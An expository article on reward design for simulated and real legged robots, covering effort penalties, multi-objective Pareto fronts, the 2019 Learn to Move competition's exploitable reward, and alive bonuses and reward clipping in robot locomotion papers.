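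The model assumes continuous time and no randomness, neither of which holds in the benchmarks. Seyde and colleagues thought the time steps were short enough for the argument to still apply, and tested this directly. In four algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2), they replaced the usual policy, which draws each action from a bell curve, with one that could only choose −1 or 1 for each joint, leaving 64 possible actions for a body with six joints.

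They trained both kinds of policy on DeepMind Control Suite tasks, including Cheetah Run, which has no control cost. Across most tasks and algorithms, the restricted policies performed about as well as the ordinary ones, and sometimes better. The ordinary policies also tended to choose extreme actions without being restricted to them, most consistently on the Finger, Walker and Quadruped tasks. In a further test, new policies learned by imitating a trained bell-curve policy, and the bang-bang imitators did well on every task except the Humanoid. The restricted policies' success therefore did not come only from better exploration.

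The agent's abrupt switching is close to optimal for the stated task, but it makes the policy a poor fit for a robot because it can wear out motors and gearboxes. Designers of real legged robots often add energy penalties for this reason, and these sometimes also produce more natural gaits.

### What the penalties changed

Seyde and colleagues also tested effort penalties. One version subtracted half the average squared action, so full torque at every joint reduced the reward by 0.5 per step on tasks where the maximum was 1. They combined this penalty with sparse rewards. On the Walker and Quadruped, for example, they set every reward below 0.5 to zero and rescaled the rest to range from 0 to 1, so an agent received no task reward until it was doing fairly well.

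The Gaussian policies solved the sparse Cartpole and Walker tasks without the penalty, but with it they failed on all three sparse tasks. Their returns settled at zero, which is what an agent gets for leaving its motors off. The problem is harsher here than for an untrained HalfCheetah agent because small movements are penalized and earn no reward.

The bang-bang policies solved the same penalised tasks. Every action they can take has a square of 1, so they lose 0.5 points at every step. When episodes have equal length, this constant penalty can't change which of them is best. On Gym's HalfCheetah, a bang-bang policy would likewise lose 600 points in every episode, so the penalty would not discourage exploration.

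On Walker and Quadruped tasks where rewards were not sparse, Seyde and colleagues tried a squared penalty on the actions, a penalty on the change from one action to the next, and both together. The actions became smaller and smoother, but the gaits were only slightly more robust to disturbances such as delayed or noisy sensor readings, and the Quadruped scored lower on the original reward. Each comparison is based on four training runs. A heavier penalty can thus make movement gentler but also slow learning or worsen the gait, and a designer who has to fix the weight before training can't know how much of either to expect.

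### Keeping speed and effort apart

The control weight sets how heavily effort is penalised relative to the reward for speed. At the HalfCheetah's default of 0.1, the penalty for full torque at one joint cancels the reward for 0.1 metres per second of speed. Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones the choice of weight. The environment returns speed and effort as separate numbers, and the learner produces a set of policies that balance the two differently.

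The standard software for this is MO-Gymnasium, which also contains the multi-objective Ant. According to the Farama Foundation's *mo-halfcheetah* page, weights of 1.0 for running forward and 0.1 for the control cost recover the ordinary HalfCheetah task. The library's environments deliberately have no predefined weights, according to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2024), which illustrate this with several HalfCheetah policies that balance speed against saving the battery.

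Researchers use dominance to decide which policies belong in the collection. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal. All such policies together make up the Pareto set, and their scores, plotted with one axis per objective, form the Pareto front.

Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, turned seven MuJoCo tasks into multi-objective ones, including a HalfCheetah with speed and energy efficiency as its objectives. The simplest way to find a front is to pick some weights and train a separate policy for each. Their method begins like that, with a short warm-up on evenly spaced weights, and then decides where further training would help most:

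1. For each policy, it fits an S-shaped curve to past training results. The curve predicts how much each objective would improve if training continued with a given weight.
2. It selects the combinations of policy and weight that should improve the front most.
3. It trains those policies with a version of PPO that estimates future speed and future effort separately, so that a change of weight doesn't make the estimates useless.
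4. It adds the new policies to an archive, drops any that another policy dominates, and starts again.

Xu and colleagues measured hypervolume and sparsity. For two objectives, hypervolume is the area between the front and a fixed reference point, and a larger area is better. Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring points on the front. On the HalfCheetah, their method reached a hypervolume of 5.77 million over six runs, against 5.66 million for separate training on preselected weights. The two methods differed much more in sparsity, which was about 36 times lower with their method. A single general policy that adapted quickly to each weight had the lowest hypervolume, at 5.18 million.

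The method did less well in one corner of the Walker2D's front. A policy had to spend a long time in a local optimum before it could improve enough to reach that corner, and the prediction curves, which extrapolate from recent progress, didn't predict that more training would help. Separating the objectives doesn't remove this learning problem, since each policy still trains on a weighted sum of them.

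### From a sprint to a trot

The following invented gaits show how the control weight affects which policy scores highest. The squared norm is the sum of the six squared actions, so it lies between 0 and 6. Each score is the reward per step, v − c × squared norm, where c is the control weight.

| Gait | Speed | Squared norm | Score at c = 0.1 | Score at c = 1.5 | Score at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
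| Sprint | 8 m/s | 5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | −7 |
| Trot | 5 m/s | 2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | −1 |
| Walk | 2 m/s | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Rest | 0 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the default weight of 0.1, the sprint is the best gait by a wide margin. It is 3 metres per second faster than the trot and adds 3 to the squared norm, so the two tie at c = 1. Above that the trot is best, until it ties with rest at c = 2.5. Doubling or even quintupling the default weight would therefore leave the best gait unchanged, while raising it thirtyfold would make rest the best option.

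None of the four gaits dominates another, because each faster gait also takes more effort. Staying at rest is Pareto optimal too, both in the example and in the real HalfCheetah, because no policy can use less than zero effort. A multi-objective learner that works properly will therefore include among its best policies one that keeps the robot still.

### Gaits that no weight selects

The walk is also Pareto optimal, but it doesn't come first at any control weight, so a researcher can't get it by tuning the weight. It beats the trot only when the weight is above 3, and it beats rest only when the weight is below 2.

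The reason is visible on a graph of speed against squared norm, where all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line with slope c. The best gait is the last point this line touches as it slides towards higher speed and lower effort. The walk, at 2 metres per second and a squared norm of 1, lies below the line from rest to the trot, which passes through 2.5 metres per second at that squared norm. So whatever its slope, the sliding line passes the walk before it has passed both rest and the trot. A front with a dent like this is non-convex, and a weighted sum can't reach the points inside the dent. Hu and Luo (2024) acknowledge this limitation for methods like theirs in *PA2D-MORL*.

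The missing gait matters to an operator who needs a steady 2 metres per second in every episode. If only long-run averages count, an operator could let the cheetah trot in half of its episodes and rest in the other half. That averages 2.5 metres per second at a squared norm of 1, which is better than the walk.

Hu and Luo suggest the Tchebycheff approach as a possible remedy. It starts from an ideal point, here 8 metres per second with no effort, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. Suppose effort has four times the weight of speed. The walk falls short by 6 in speed and by 4 × 1 = 4 in effort, so its largest shortfall is 6. The largest shortfall is 8 for both the trot and rest, and 20 for the sprint, so the walk is now the policy chosen.

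Hu and Luo's own method still trains with weighted sums. It chooses the weights so that each training step should improve all the objectives, and it keeps every policy that no other dominates, even if that policy would not score highest under any weights. Later in training, it also finds the largest gaps in the front and trains the policies on either side of each gap to fill it. They say that this fine-tuning can also reach the non-convex parts of the front.

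### Faster ways to the same front

Most of the recent progress on the HalfCheetah has been in speed and convenience, because several methods already find nearly the same front. In Hu and Luo's comparison of five methods, every hypervolume was between 5.74 and 5.79 million. Hu and Luo's own method averaged 5.787 million and Xu and colleagues' method averaged 5.782 million, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The gap was larger on the Walker2D, where the same two methods scored 5.74 and 4.85 million.

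Hu and Luo's efficiency objective is the negative sum of squared actions plus a constant that keeps it positive. The constant enlarges the hypervolume for every method, so a 1% difference in hypervolume isn't a 1% difference in speed or effort.

Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *MO-Playground*, moved the whole process onto a graphics processor, which can simulate thousands of robots at once. Their method, MORLAX, trains a network that takes a set of weights and outputs a complete policy for them, so a user can change the balance without retraining. On the Cheetah, HYPER-MORL, an earlier method that ran on ordinary processors, took 83 minutes to reach a hypervolume that MORLAX reached in 144 seconds. Another method, AMOR, reached it in 54 seconds, and its final hypervolume was almost the same as MORLAX's (5.74 million against 5.75 million). Janwani and colleagues attribute AMOR's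 faster time to the simplicity of the task, since the Cheetah is stable when it stands and has only two objectives. On their other four robots, MORLAX reached the common target much sooner than AMOR.

In *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026) build a Pareto front from policies already trained for single objectives, such as speed alone. Their method, MAPEX, reuses these policies and their stored experience. This suits the common case in which a team starts to care about energy only after it has a robot that runs.

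### Someone still has to choose

A Pareto front lets the user choose a trade-off after training instead of before. This choice is better informed because the user can watch the sprint and the trot before picking one. But as Xu and colleagues point out, a human still has to select the preference. The right preference may also change from day to day. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move fast when energy is plentiful and carefully when it is scarce.

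Stating a preference as numbers is awkward when the objectives have different units, and the numbers can easily mislead. In MO-Gymnasium's HalfCheetah, for example, version 5 changed the scale of the control cost, so a pair of weights copied from version 4 now expresses a different preference. *A distributional view on multi-objective policy optimization* (2020) tries to avoid this problem by making preferences independent of scale.

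Some weights are also built into the objectives themselves. In *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025), the Ant's objectives are its speeds in two directions, but the reward definitions also include an alive bonus of 1 and a control cost equal to the sum of squared actions. The user can choose a direction but can't change the balance between moving and saving effort, which the designer fixed.

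Someone must first choose the objectives. One task in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has five, including two that reward fast rotation of the left and right elbows, but none concerns posture. Janwani and colleagues note that people often want qualities, such as naturalness, that are hard to express mathematically. On the HalfCheetah, neither the speed objective nor the effort objective depends on which way up the body is. If wriggling along on its back took the least effort of any way to move at 1 metre per second, the learner would be right to include it in the Pareto set.

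## A 2019 walking competition whose reward could be earned without walking

In 2019, 323 teams entered Learn to Move: Walk Around, an official competition of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and trained agents on a reward the organisers had chosen. The organisers describe the competition in Song, Kidziński and colleagues (2021), *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation*. Each agent controlled a simulated human with seven body segments, eight joints and 22 muscles by sending one excitation signal to each muscle. It received readings from the body and a map of target velocities, which can be pictured as a grid of arrows on the ground around the body. The agent had to match these velocities while using little muscle effort.

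An episode in the final round lasted up to 2,500 steps of 0.01 seconds, or 25 seconds. It ended early if the pelvis dropped below 0.6 metres, according to Kolesnikov and Khrulkov's paper on the second-place entry, *Sample Efficient Ensemble Learning with Catalyst.RL* (2020). Round 1 ran from 6 June to 13 October, and places in Round 2 were reserved for the top 50 teams, according to AIcrowd's official competition page, *NeurIPS 2019* (2019).

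### Paid by the second

The third-placed entrant, Akimov (2019), in *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation*, gives the form of the Round 1 reward. It had an alive bonus for every simulation step and a footstep reward for every footstep. The footstep reward was a bonus minus a velocity cost and an effort cost. Akimov doesn't give the environment's weights, but Song and colleagues list them for the final version of the reward:

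| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Alive bonus | Each simulation step without a fall | 0.1 |
| Footstep bonus | Duration of the footstep in seconds | 10 |
| Velocity cost | Metres by which the pelvis's movement during the footstep differs from the movement the arrows prescribe | 3 |
| Effort cost | Sum of the squared muscle activations, added up over the footstep in seconds | 1 |

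The alive bonus was probably the same in Round 1. In luisenp's forum thread *Questions about evaluation set up*, an entrant reported that a model fell after 52 steps and scored 5 points, and an organiser replied that this seemed about right. The other Round 1 weights are unconfirmed, so the sums below assume they didn't change.

At 100 steps per second, the alive bonus is worth 10 points per second, and so is the footstep bonus. Song and colleagues chose the large footstep weight to make sure that every footstep earned a positive reward. They made the bonus proportional to time so that an agent couldn't gain by taking many small steps instead of a few large ones. Both are sensible precautions, but neither depends on the footstep going anywhere. An agent that steps on the spot while the arrows prescribe a speed of v metres per second still receives, for every second of stepping,

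10 − 3v − effort

If effort is small, this is positive at any target speed up to about 3.3 metres per second, well above walking pace.

### The complaint on GitHub

An entrant, luckeciano, raised this with the organisers on the project's GitHub page in *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?* luckeciano pointed out that the positive reward came only from the alive bonus and the duration of footsteps. A controller could therefore stay at its starting position and either step on the spot or make one footstep last the whole episode. luckeciano argued that this would take little effort and incur no velocity penalty, because the target velocity there was zero.

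The last part was wrong. When an organiser asked where the zero came from, luckeciano checked again and found that the map had an arrow at the start, not just a point, so a motionless agent was penalised for velocity deviation. But the penalty was small. In one test for which luckeciano had printed the components of the footstep reward, a single footstep earned 47 points and lost only about 10 to effort and velocity deviation combined. The entrant warned that the top submissions might not walk at all.

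The correction weakens the complaint without refuting it. The agent lost about a fifth of what it earned, so luckeciano's "almost all the possible reward" was an exaggeration. The figures also suggest that the agent was tested at a low target speed. If all 47 points were footstep bonus at the final weight, the footstep lasted 4.7 seconds, and a loss of 10 points means that the arrows prescribed at most 0.7 metres per second on average. PARL's *NeurIPS2019 Learn to Move Challenge*, the winning team's notes on its code, gives about 1.3 metres per second for the basic walk from which the team started training. At that target speed, the velocity cost would have been 18 points, and the agent would still have kept 29, minus the cost of its effort, without going anywhere.

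The fault was easy to find because the environment's code was public and luckeciano could print each reward term separately. The total alone would not have shown that most of the agent's reward came from the passage of time. Entrants also had a motive to study the formula, since someone who trained an agent to walk might lose to someone who hadn't.

### Two bonuses of 500 points

luckeciano suggested adding a term for movement, or at least changing the weights. The organiser thanked the entrant and said nothing more in that discussion. On 6 October, a week before the end of Round 1, the organisers published a new reward for Round 2. AIcrowd's page gives no reason for the change, so the complaint may or may not have prompted it.

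The new reward kept the alive bonus and the footstep terms, and added 500 points for each of two target locations. The arrows first pointed towards one location. If the agent stayed within 0.3 metres of it for two to four seconds, it received the bonus, and the arrows switched to the second location.

Before Round 2 began, Seungmoon Song, one of the organisers, opened a forum thread for concerns about the new reward. The forum's index, AIcrowd's *About the NeurIPS 2019*, shows no replies to the thread.

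The table compares three agents that stay up for 25 seconds. It assumes a target speed of 1.3 metres per second for the two that don't travel, and leaves out effort.

| | Stands, completes no footstep | Steps on the spot | Follows the arrows exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive bonus | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Footstep bonus | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Velocity cost | 0 | −97.5 | 0 |
| **Total, Round 1 terms** | **250** | **402.5** | **500** |
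| Target bonuses | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Total, Round 2 terms** | **250** | **402.5** | **1,500** |

Round 1 episodes may have been shorter than 2,500 steps. Surviving that long would earn 250 points by itself, but Akimov's agent scored only about 165 in Round 1, and an entrant in luisenp's thread reported 140 to 150. A limit of 1,000 steps would fit these scores, since it caps the total at 200. The shorter limit would reduce every figure in the Round 1 total by the same proportion, so the comparison would not change.

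Under the Round 1 terms, a perfect walker outscores an agent that steps on the spot, provided that the penalty for the extra effort of walking is less than 3.9 points per second. But a competition also has to rank imperfect entries. A walker that follows the arrows exactly earns 20 points per second, so it must stay up for just over 20 of the 25 seconds to match the 402.5 points of an agent stepping on the spot. If it walks perfectly for 15 seconds and then falls, it scores 300 and ranks below that agent.

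The target bonuses corrected this. A walker that collects the first bonus and falls after 10 seconds scores 700. The agent that steps on the spot earns the same as before, but this is now about a quarter of the maximum instead of four-fifths.

### Agents that learned to stand first

Akimov's training runs show that luckeciano's worry was realistic. Early in training the agents "refused to move", so Akimov added a bonus for pelvis speed, a penalty for crossed legs and a further penalty for effort. Akimov also switched off the environment's velocity cost for this first stage, so that the agent could learn to move in any direction before learning to follow the arrows.

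Akimov then compared two ways of estimating future reward. In the usual method, a network called the critic predicts a single number for all the reward terms. Akimov's critic predicted each term separately, and the agent maximised their weighted sum. The rewards and training set-up were otherwise identical. For about 30 hours, the agent with the ordinary critic learned only to stand with minimal effort and then to make small steps with its right leg. It later began to travel and levelled off at about 140 points. The agent with the split critic moved from the beginning and reached about 160.

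Both agents had the same reward and the one that moved early scored higher, so standing was a local optimum here, as it was for the Humanoid agents that stood still. The comparison appears to rest on one run of each kind. The velocity cost was also off, so a motionless agent lost even less than it would have in the competition.

An agent receives the Round 2 bonuses only after it has walked to a target and stopped there, so they did not make walking easier to learn. Akimov's agent could already approach the target, but it needed another 160 hours of training to stand reliably at its centre.

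Discounting adds to the difficulty. With Akimov's discount factor of 0.99, if the agent chooses an action at every simulation step, a 500-point bonus 10 seconds ahead is worth 500 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.02 points, now. The alive bonus is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points. At the start of an episode, the new bonus therefore hardly affects what such an agent is trained to maximise, although it dominates the competition score. Kolesnikov and Khrulkov's agents held each action for four steps, which raises the value of both bonuses to about 40 points.

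Both teams addressed this by adding their own rewards during training. Kolesnikov and Khrulkov gave a bonus that rose as the body came closer to the target. They gave another at every timestep for matching the local arrow, because the environment gave its footstep reward only when the agent completed a footstep. Akimov based a bonus on the length of the local arrow, which shrinks near the target, and gave up to 1 point per timestep where the arrow was shortest. These additions could not inflate the teams' results because the organisers scored the finished agents with the official reward.

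### Did the final entries walk?

The top three did. The final leaderboard, on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* page, has a wide gap below them:

| Place | Mean score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 |
| 2 | 1,347 |
| 3 | 1,304 |
| 4 | 285 |
| 5 | 239 |
| 6 | 103 |
| 7 | 100 |
| 8 | 63 |

Song and colleagues report that each score was the mean of five trials, so there were ten target bonuses and each added 100 points to the mean. An entry that missed two could score at most 1,300, so each of the top three must have collected at least nine, and the winner must have collected all ten. The winner also lost no more than about 10 points per trial to velocity deviation and effort, which shows that an entry could follow the arrows with little penalty.

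Song and colleagues write that only these three teams managed the task. We can't tell from the lower scores what the other agents did, because an agent that doesn't travel could have earned any of those scores. An agent that stood for the full 25 seconds would have earned 250 points under the published formula and come fifth. Stepping on the spot could have earned fourth place, even after some deduction for effort. The revision kept such agents away from the top of the table, but they could still outscore most of the field.

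In *Constant baseline solution ~60 reward*, a post on AIcrowd's forum from shortly after Round 2, an entrant describes a controller that only stands. It sends the same 22 numbers to the muscles at every step. The entrant found them by hand in about an hour, adjusting one muscle at a time and watching the result. The controller scored about 60 points, nearly enough for eighth place. If those points came from the alive bonus alone, the model stood for about six seconds.

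In another GitHub discussion, about a commented-out line involving the footstep reward, a user warned that restoring the line without other changes might lead a trained controller to stand still. The user thought the conditions for success might also have to change.

### Side steps and crossed legs

The winning agent turned towards the target, by 180 degrees in a single step if necessary, and then walked forward with a fairly natural gait. The agents in second and third place drifted towards the target, often with side steps. Song and colleagues attribute such gaits to local optima. The velocity cost did little to discourage them because it depends on the pelvis's velocity, not on which way the body faces. A side step at the right velocity is penalized no more than a forward step unless it takes more effort.

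The winning team described its method in Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2019), *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion*. The algorithm makes several predictions of future reward and subtracts a multiple of their spread from their average, which steers the agent away from actions with uncertain results. The natural gait probably came more from the order of training. According to Song and colleagues, the team first trained the model to run fast, then to run more slowly, and then to walk, which produced more natural walking than training at normal speed from the start. Song and colleagues suggest that there are few ways to run very fast, most of them close to a human sprint, but many odd ways to move slowly. The team added the arrows and the low-effort requirement only after the model could walk.

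A flaw in the simulator let one leg pass through the other. The other two teams' agents exploited this by crossing their legs, and nothing in the official reward discouraged it. Both teams added a penalty based on three lines from the pelvis, one to the head and one to each big toe. The signed volume that these lines span becomes negative when the feet swap sides, and the penalty grows as the volume becomes more negative.

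Both teams also tried rewarding bent knees to make the gait more human. Kolesnikov and Khrulkov kept the bonus, but Akimov dropped it because the agent got stuck bending its knees when the weight was high and ignored the bonus when the weight was low.

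## Weighting rewards for real legged robots

The simulated humans in the walking competition could pass one leg through the other without damage, but an odd gait on a real robot can burn out a motor. Even a good policy puts the machine at risk. In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) dropped and threw a 270 g four-legged robot 30 times to see whether it would land and keep walking. Six trials failed, and the causes included a motor that shut off from overcurrent, a dislodged battery contact and a slipped belt.

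Designers penalize torque, abrupt commands, slipping feet and hard impacts. As in the benchmarks, penalties that are too heavy can make standing still or falling score better than walking.

### A bonus that makes standing worth nothing

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, asked whether a penalty on energy could produce natural gaits without any description of a gait in the reward. Their robot was the Unitree A1, a 12 kg quadruped with 12 motors. With a target speed of v\*, the reward on each step was

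reward = 20v\* − 20 × |v − v\*| − 0.04 × P − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)²

The first term is the survival bonus. P is mechanical power, which is torque times joint speed, summed over the motors. The weights were the same at every target speed, and only the bonus changed.

At a target of 1.5 metres per second, the bonus is 30 points per step, but a motionless robot loses the same 20v\* for missing the target speed, so standing still earns zero. For a robot that moves straight ahead no faster than the target, the formula reduces to 20v − 0.04P, a forward reward minus an effort penalty.

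A bonus smaller than 20v\* would give a motionless robot a negative reward at every step, so it would do better to fall, while a larger bonus would reward it for standing still. At exactly 20v\*, standing still gives zero reward, so any gait with a positive reward is better, whatever its risk of falling.

Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, and each policy developed a different gait. The table compares the policies' energy use in simulation with that of a conventional controller, which plans forces for a stepping pattern chosen in advance and does not minimise energy. The last column is an estimate that assumes the energy figures are in joules.

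| Target speed | Gait that appeared | Energy per metre | Conventional controller | Share of the speed reward lost to the energy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot after another | 30.7 | 87.0 | 6% |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot, diagonal legs together | 41.2 | 77.2 | 10% |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, with all feet off the ground for about half of each cycle | 90.7 | 93.9 | 18% |

The same footfall patterns appeared on the real robot at average speeds of 0.40, 0.91 and 1.71 metres per second. Torque, joint speed and foot slip also fell during training, although the reward had no separate penalties for them.

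### Too little energy penalty, and too much

When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, the remaining reward depended only on speed, direction and staying up. Every policy tapped its feet at high frequency, which earned this reward in simulation. One fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds. The policies could not transfer to the real robot, and such rapid joint movements can burn out the motors.

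Their ablation removed the penalty but did not test heavier ones. The measured energies suggest that standing would earn more than moving at energy weights above roughly 0.22 for the bounce, 0.42 for the trot and 0.65 for the walk, which are between 5 and 16 times the weight used. A slower or more efficient gait might still earn more than standing at those weights, so they are lower limits on the weight at which the reward becomes misspecified.

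Training could get stuck well before that. Even at 0.04, the robot learned to stand still after about 500 of 15,000 rounds of training, and only then began to move. Training a single policy for the whole range of speeds from the beginning also failed. That policy learned to walk and trot but never to bounce, even though bouncing uses less energy than trotting at high speed. The single-speed training had shown that bouncing also earned more reward. Fu and colleagues solved this by having the new policy imitate the three single-speed specialists early in training.

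The reward alone did not produce a good gait. On flat ground, all ten training runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. On slightly bumpy ground, the robot learned to lift its feet, so it needed no reward for foot clearance. *HuMBLE*, which teaches humanoids to walk from human motion, also roughened the simulated ground, without changing the reward, when its Unitree G1 robot kept its ankles too stiff and stumbled outside the simulator.

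Mechanical power is also an imperfect measure of the strain on a motor. A motor that holds a joint still does no mechanical work, however much torque it applies, so the formula doesn't penalise a crouch, even though a real motor draws current and heats up in that position. The Ant's control cost, which squares the action, would penalise it.

### Clipping the total at zero

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 4,096 robots at once and trained the quadruped ANYmal C to cross rough terrain in under 20 minutes. Their reward has nine terms and no alive bonus. Two terms reward the robot for following commands:

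exp(−(velocity error)²/0.25) + 0.5 × exp(−(turning error)²/0.25)

Together they give at most 1.5. (The paper multiplies every term by the time step of 0.02 seconds, which doesn't change their relative weights.) Of the other seven terms, six penalise vertical movement, rocking, joint motion, torque, collisions and changes in the target angles, and one encourages longer steps.

An untrained robot can easily lose more points than it gains. Moving up or down at 0.7 metres per second subtracts 1.96 points by itself. The episode ends when the robot's body touches the ground, so, as usual when penalties exceed rewards, falling at once limits the total loss.

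legged_gym, the code released with the paper, has a setting that prevents this by replacing any negative total reward with zero. The developers explain in a code comment that this avoids early termination problems, but the paper doesn't discuss it. The setting is still on by default in software derived from legged_gym, according to LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* page, so researchers can use it without choosing to.

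Clipping the reward at zero removes the incentive to fall, because no step can have a negative reward and ending an episode early never gains anything. But it also hides differences between bad behaviours, as these invented examples show. The last column shows the effect of adding a constant bonus of 3 instead.

| Behaviour | Reward for following commands | Penalties | Total | Clipped total | Total plus 3 |
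|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrashing | 0.3 | 2.8 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trembling | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Shuffling | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

An agent that goes from thrashing to trembling has cut its penalties by 82%, but its clipped reward is still zero. It can learn only from the occasional steps on which random variation raises the total above zero. A bonus of 3 preserves all the differences in reward but also rewards a robot for standing.

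Clipping can reverse the ranking of two gaits because it applies to each step separately. Suppose both gaits earn 1 point per step for following commands. A smooth gait has a penalty of 0.6 on every step, and a jerky one alternates between no penalty and a penalty of 3. Over two steps, the smooth gait earns 0.8 and the jerky one −1. After clipping, the smooth gait still earns 0.8, but the jerky one earns 1 because the −2 from its penalized step becomes 0.

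For a real robot, the discarded part of the penalty matters most. If a hard impact has a penalty of 10 and the step would otherwise have earned 1, the robot loses only 1 point, and it would lose the same amount for an impact ten times as hard.

Even with clipping, the designer still has to choose all nine weights. Rudin and colleagues found that their robots always learned to trot, but often dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low. They adjusted the weights by hand until the gait was suitable for the real robot. They reduced the torque penalties for the lighter A1, and had to add a reward for standing on one foot for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Fast training makes this trial and error practical, and some researchers now use language models for part of it.

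### How much standing still earns

Rudin and colleagues' reward has no alive bonus, but a robot that stands still when commanded to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second still gets 0.5 points per step for not turning. Any positive term that a motionless robot can collect works like an alive bonus. The constant labelled "alive" or "survival" in a reward table may therefore be only a small part of the reward for standing still.

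Recent reward tables give survival very different weights. Flores Alvarez and colleagues give their small quadruped, MiNI-Q, a survival reward of 0.2. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also uses 0.2 for a simulated rat, while HuMBLE uses 30 for its humanoids. The table compares a robot that stands still with one that perfectly follows a command to walk straight ahead, leaving out effort penalties and rewards for gait style.

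| Robot and commanded speed | Named alive reward | Standing still | Following perfectly | Standing as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, any target v\* | 20v\* | 0 | 20v\* | 0% |
| Simulated rat, 0.4 m/s | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| ANYmal C, 1 m/s | None | 0.52 | 1.5 | 35% |
| MiNI-Q, 0.15 m/s | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 43% |
| HuMBLE humanoids, 1 m/s | 30 | 35.1 | 40 | 88% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the fall-risk inequality implies that ANYmal should walk if its risk of falling is below 1.9% per step. A HuMBLE humanoid should walk only if its risk is below 0.14% per step, or about one fall every 14 seconds. A policy early in training could hardly fall that rarely, but HuMBLE adds this reward for following commands only after the policy has learned to walk by imitating a teacher that tracks human motion. The 30 points cancel out of the comparison for a robot that already stays up.

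HuMBLE's 30-point survival reward is meant to keep the total reward positive, but it does not quite guarantee this. While the teacher learns to track human motion, the reward includes a penalty that grows with the square of each tracking error, without limit. On the G1, ignoring the terms for smoothness and foot movement, the total becomes negative once the normalised error in every tracked quantity exceeds about 3.5. A separate rule prevents many of these cases by ending the episode when the torso strays too far from the reference motion.

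HuMBLE ends an episode when the robot falls, when its feet collide, or when a contact force exceeds 6,000 newtons on the G1 or 12,000 on the larger Atlas robots. The robot then loses all later survival rewards, so the large constant survival reward strongly favors gentle steps.

The weight on a torque penalty means little without the size of the torques it applies to. MiNI-Q's weight is 10, while ANYmal's is only 0.00002. But each of MiNI-Q's eight motors can produce at most 0.228 newton-metres in simulation, so running them all at full torque subtracts 8 × 0.228² × 10 = 4.2 points per step. The Ant loses nearly as much at full torque. ANYmal would lose about 0.4 points per step if each of its 12 motors produced 40 newton-metres.

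A survival reward of 0.2 can't offset such penalties. MiNI-Q also loses the square of each change in its eight action values, so changing each by just 0.16 cancels the 0.2. If a fall ended the episode, an untrained agent would have good reason to fall. But MiNI-Q has to walk on either side of its body and recover after being dropped upside down, so turning over can't sensibly end its episode. If it doesn't, negative rewards are as harmless here as they were for the 2015 biped that had to get up. The robot receives its "survival" reward for touching the ground, so the reward is more a small incentive to land than a bonus for staying alive.

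*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trains one policy to control many kinds of legged and wheeled robots. It lists an alive reward of 1 alongside penalties for torque, joint acceleration and unwanted body movement, but gives no weights for the penalties, so readers can't judge the alive reward's relative size. The formula that rewards following velocity commands also lacks a minus sign, so as printed it gives larger rewards for larger errors. This is presumably a misprint, since the trained robots do follow commands.

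LocoFormer's training also changes what the alive reward does. The policy first gets a period, up to a set length, to learn how its new body behaves. If it falls in that period, it starts another trial, remembers the earlier one and keeps collecting rewards. Every policy therefore receives nearly the same total bonus during the period, however often it falls. A fall cuts the bonus short only in the final trial. This suits a robot that has to experiment before it can walk. In one test, a robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third.

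### Can an alive reward leave behaviour alone?

Bhattasali and colleagues write that their alive reward discourages early termination "without shaping behavior". Their rat exists only in simulation, and its reward is simple enough to test the statement. For moving tasks, each step earns

reward = 0.2 + 0.6 × A + 0.2 × B

A rises linearly from 0 for a motionless rat to 1 at the target speed, then falls above it. B is positive only within 0.1 metres per second of the target. There are no penalties. A training episode lasts 100 steps, or three seconds, but ends early if the trunk or upper limbs touch the ground or the body tilts by more than 45 degrees.

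Since no reward is negative, the rat would have nothing to gain from falling even without the alive reward. The 0.2 raises the value of standing still from 0 to 20 points per episode. If a clumsy rat with a target of 0.4 metres per second moves at half that speed and falls after 30 steps, it earns 0.5 per step, or 15 points in all, which is less than a motionless rat earns. Without the alive reward, it would earn 9 points and the motionless rat none. The alive reward therefore reverses their ranking, and the clumsy rat has to stay up for more than 40 steps to score higher.

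So the statement is true if every rat stays up for the whole episode, but false if some fall. The effect is mild compared with the Humanoid's, because standing earns only a fifth of the maximum reward. It could still matter because Bhattasali and colleagues trained the rat with ARS, the search method that had produced policies that stood still on the benchmarks with alive bonuses. Their rat did learn to walk, trot and bound. They varied the body, the controller and the way it drives the joints, but reported no comparison without the alive reward.

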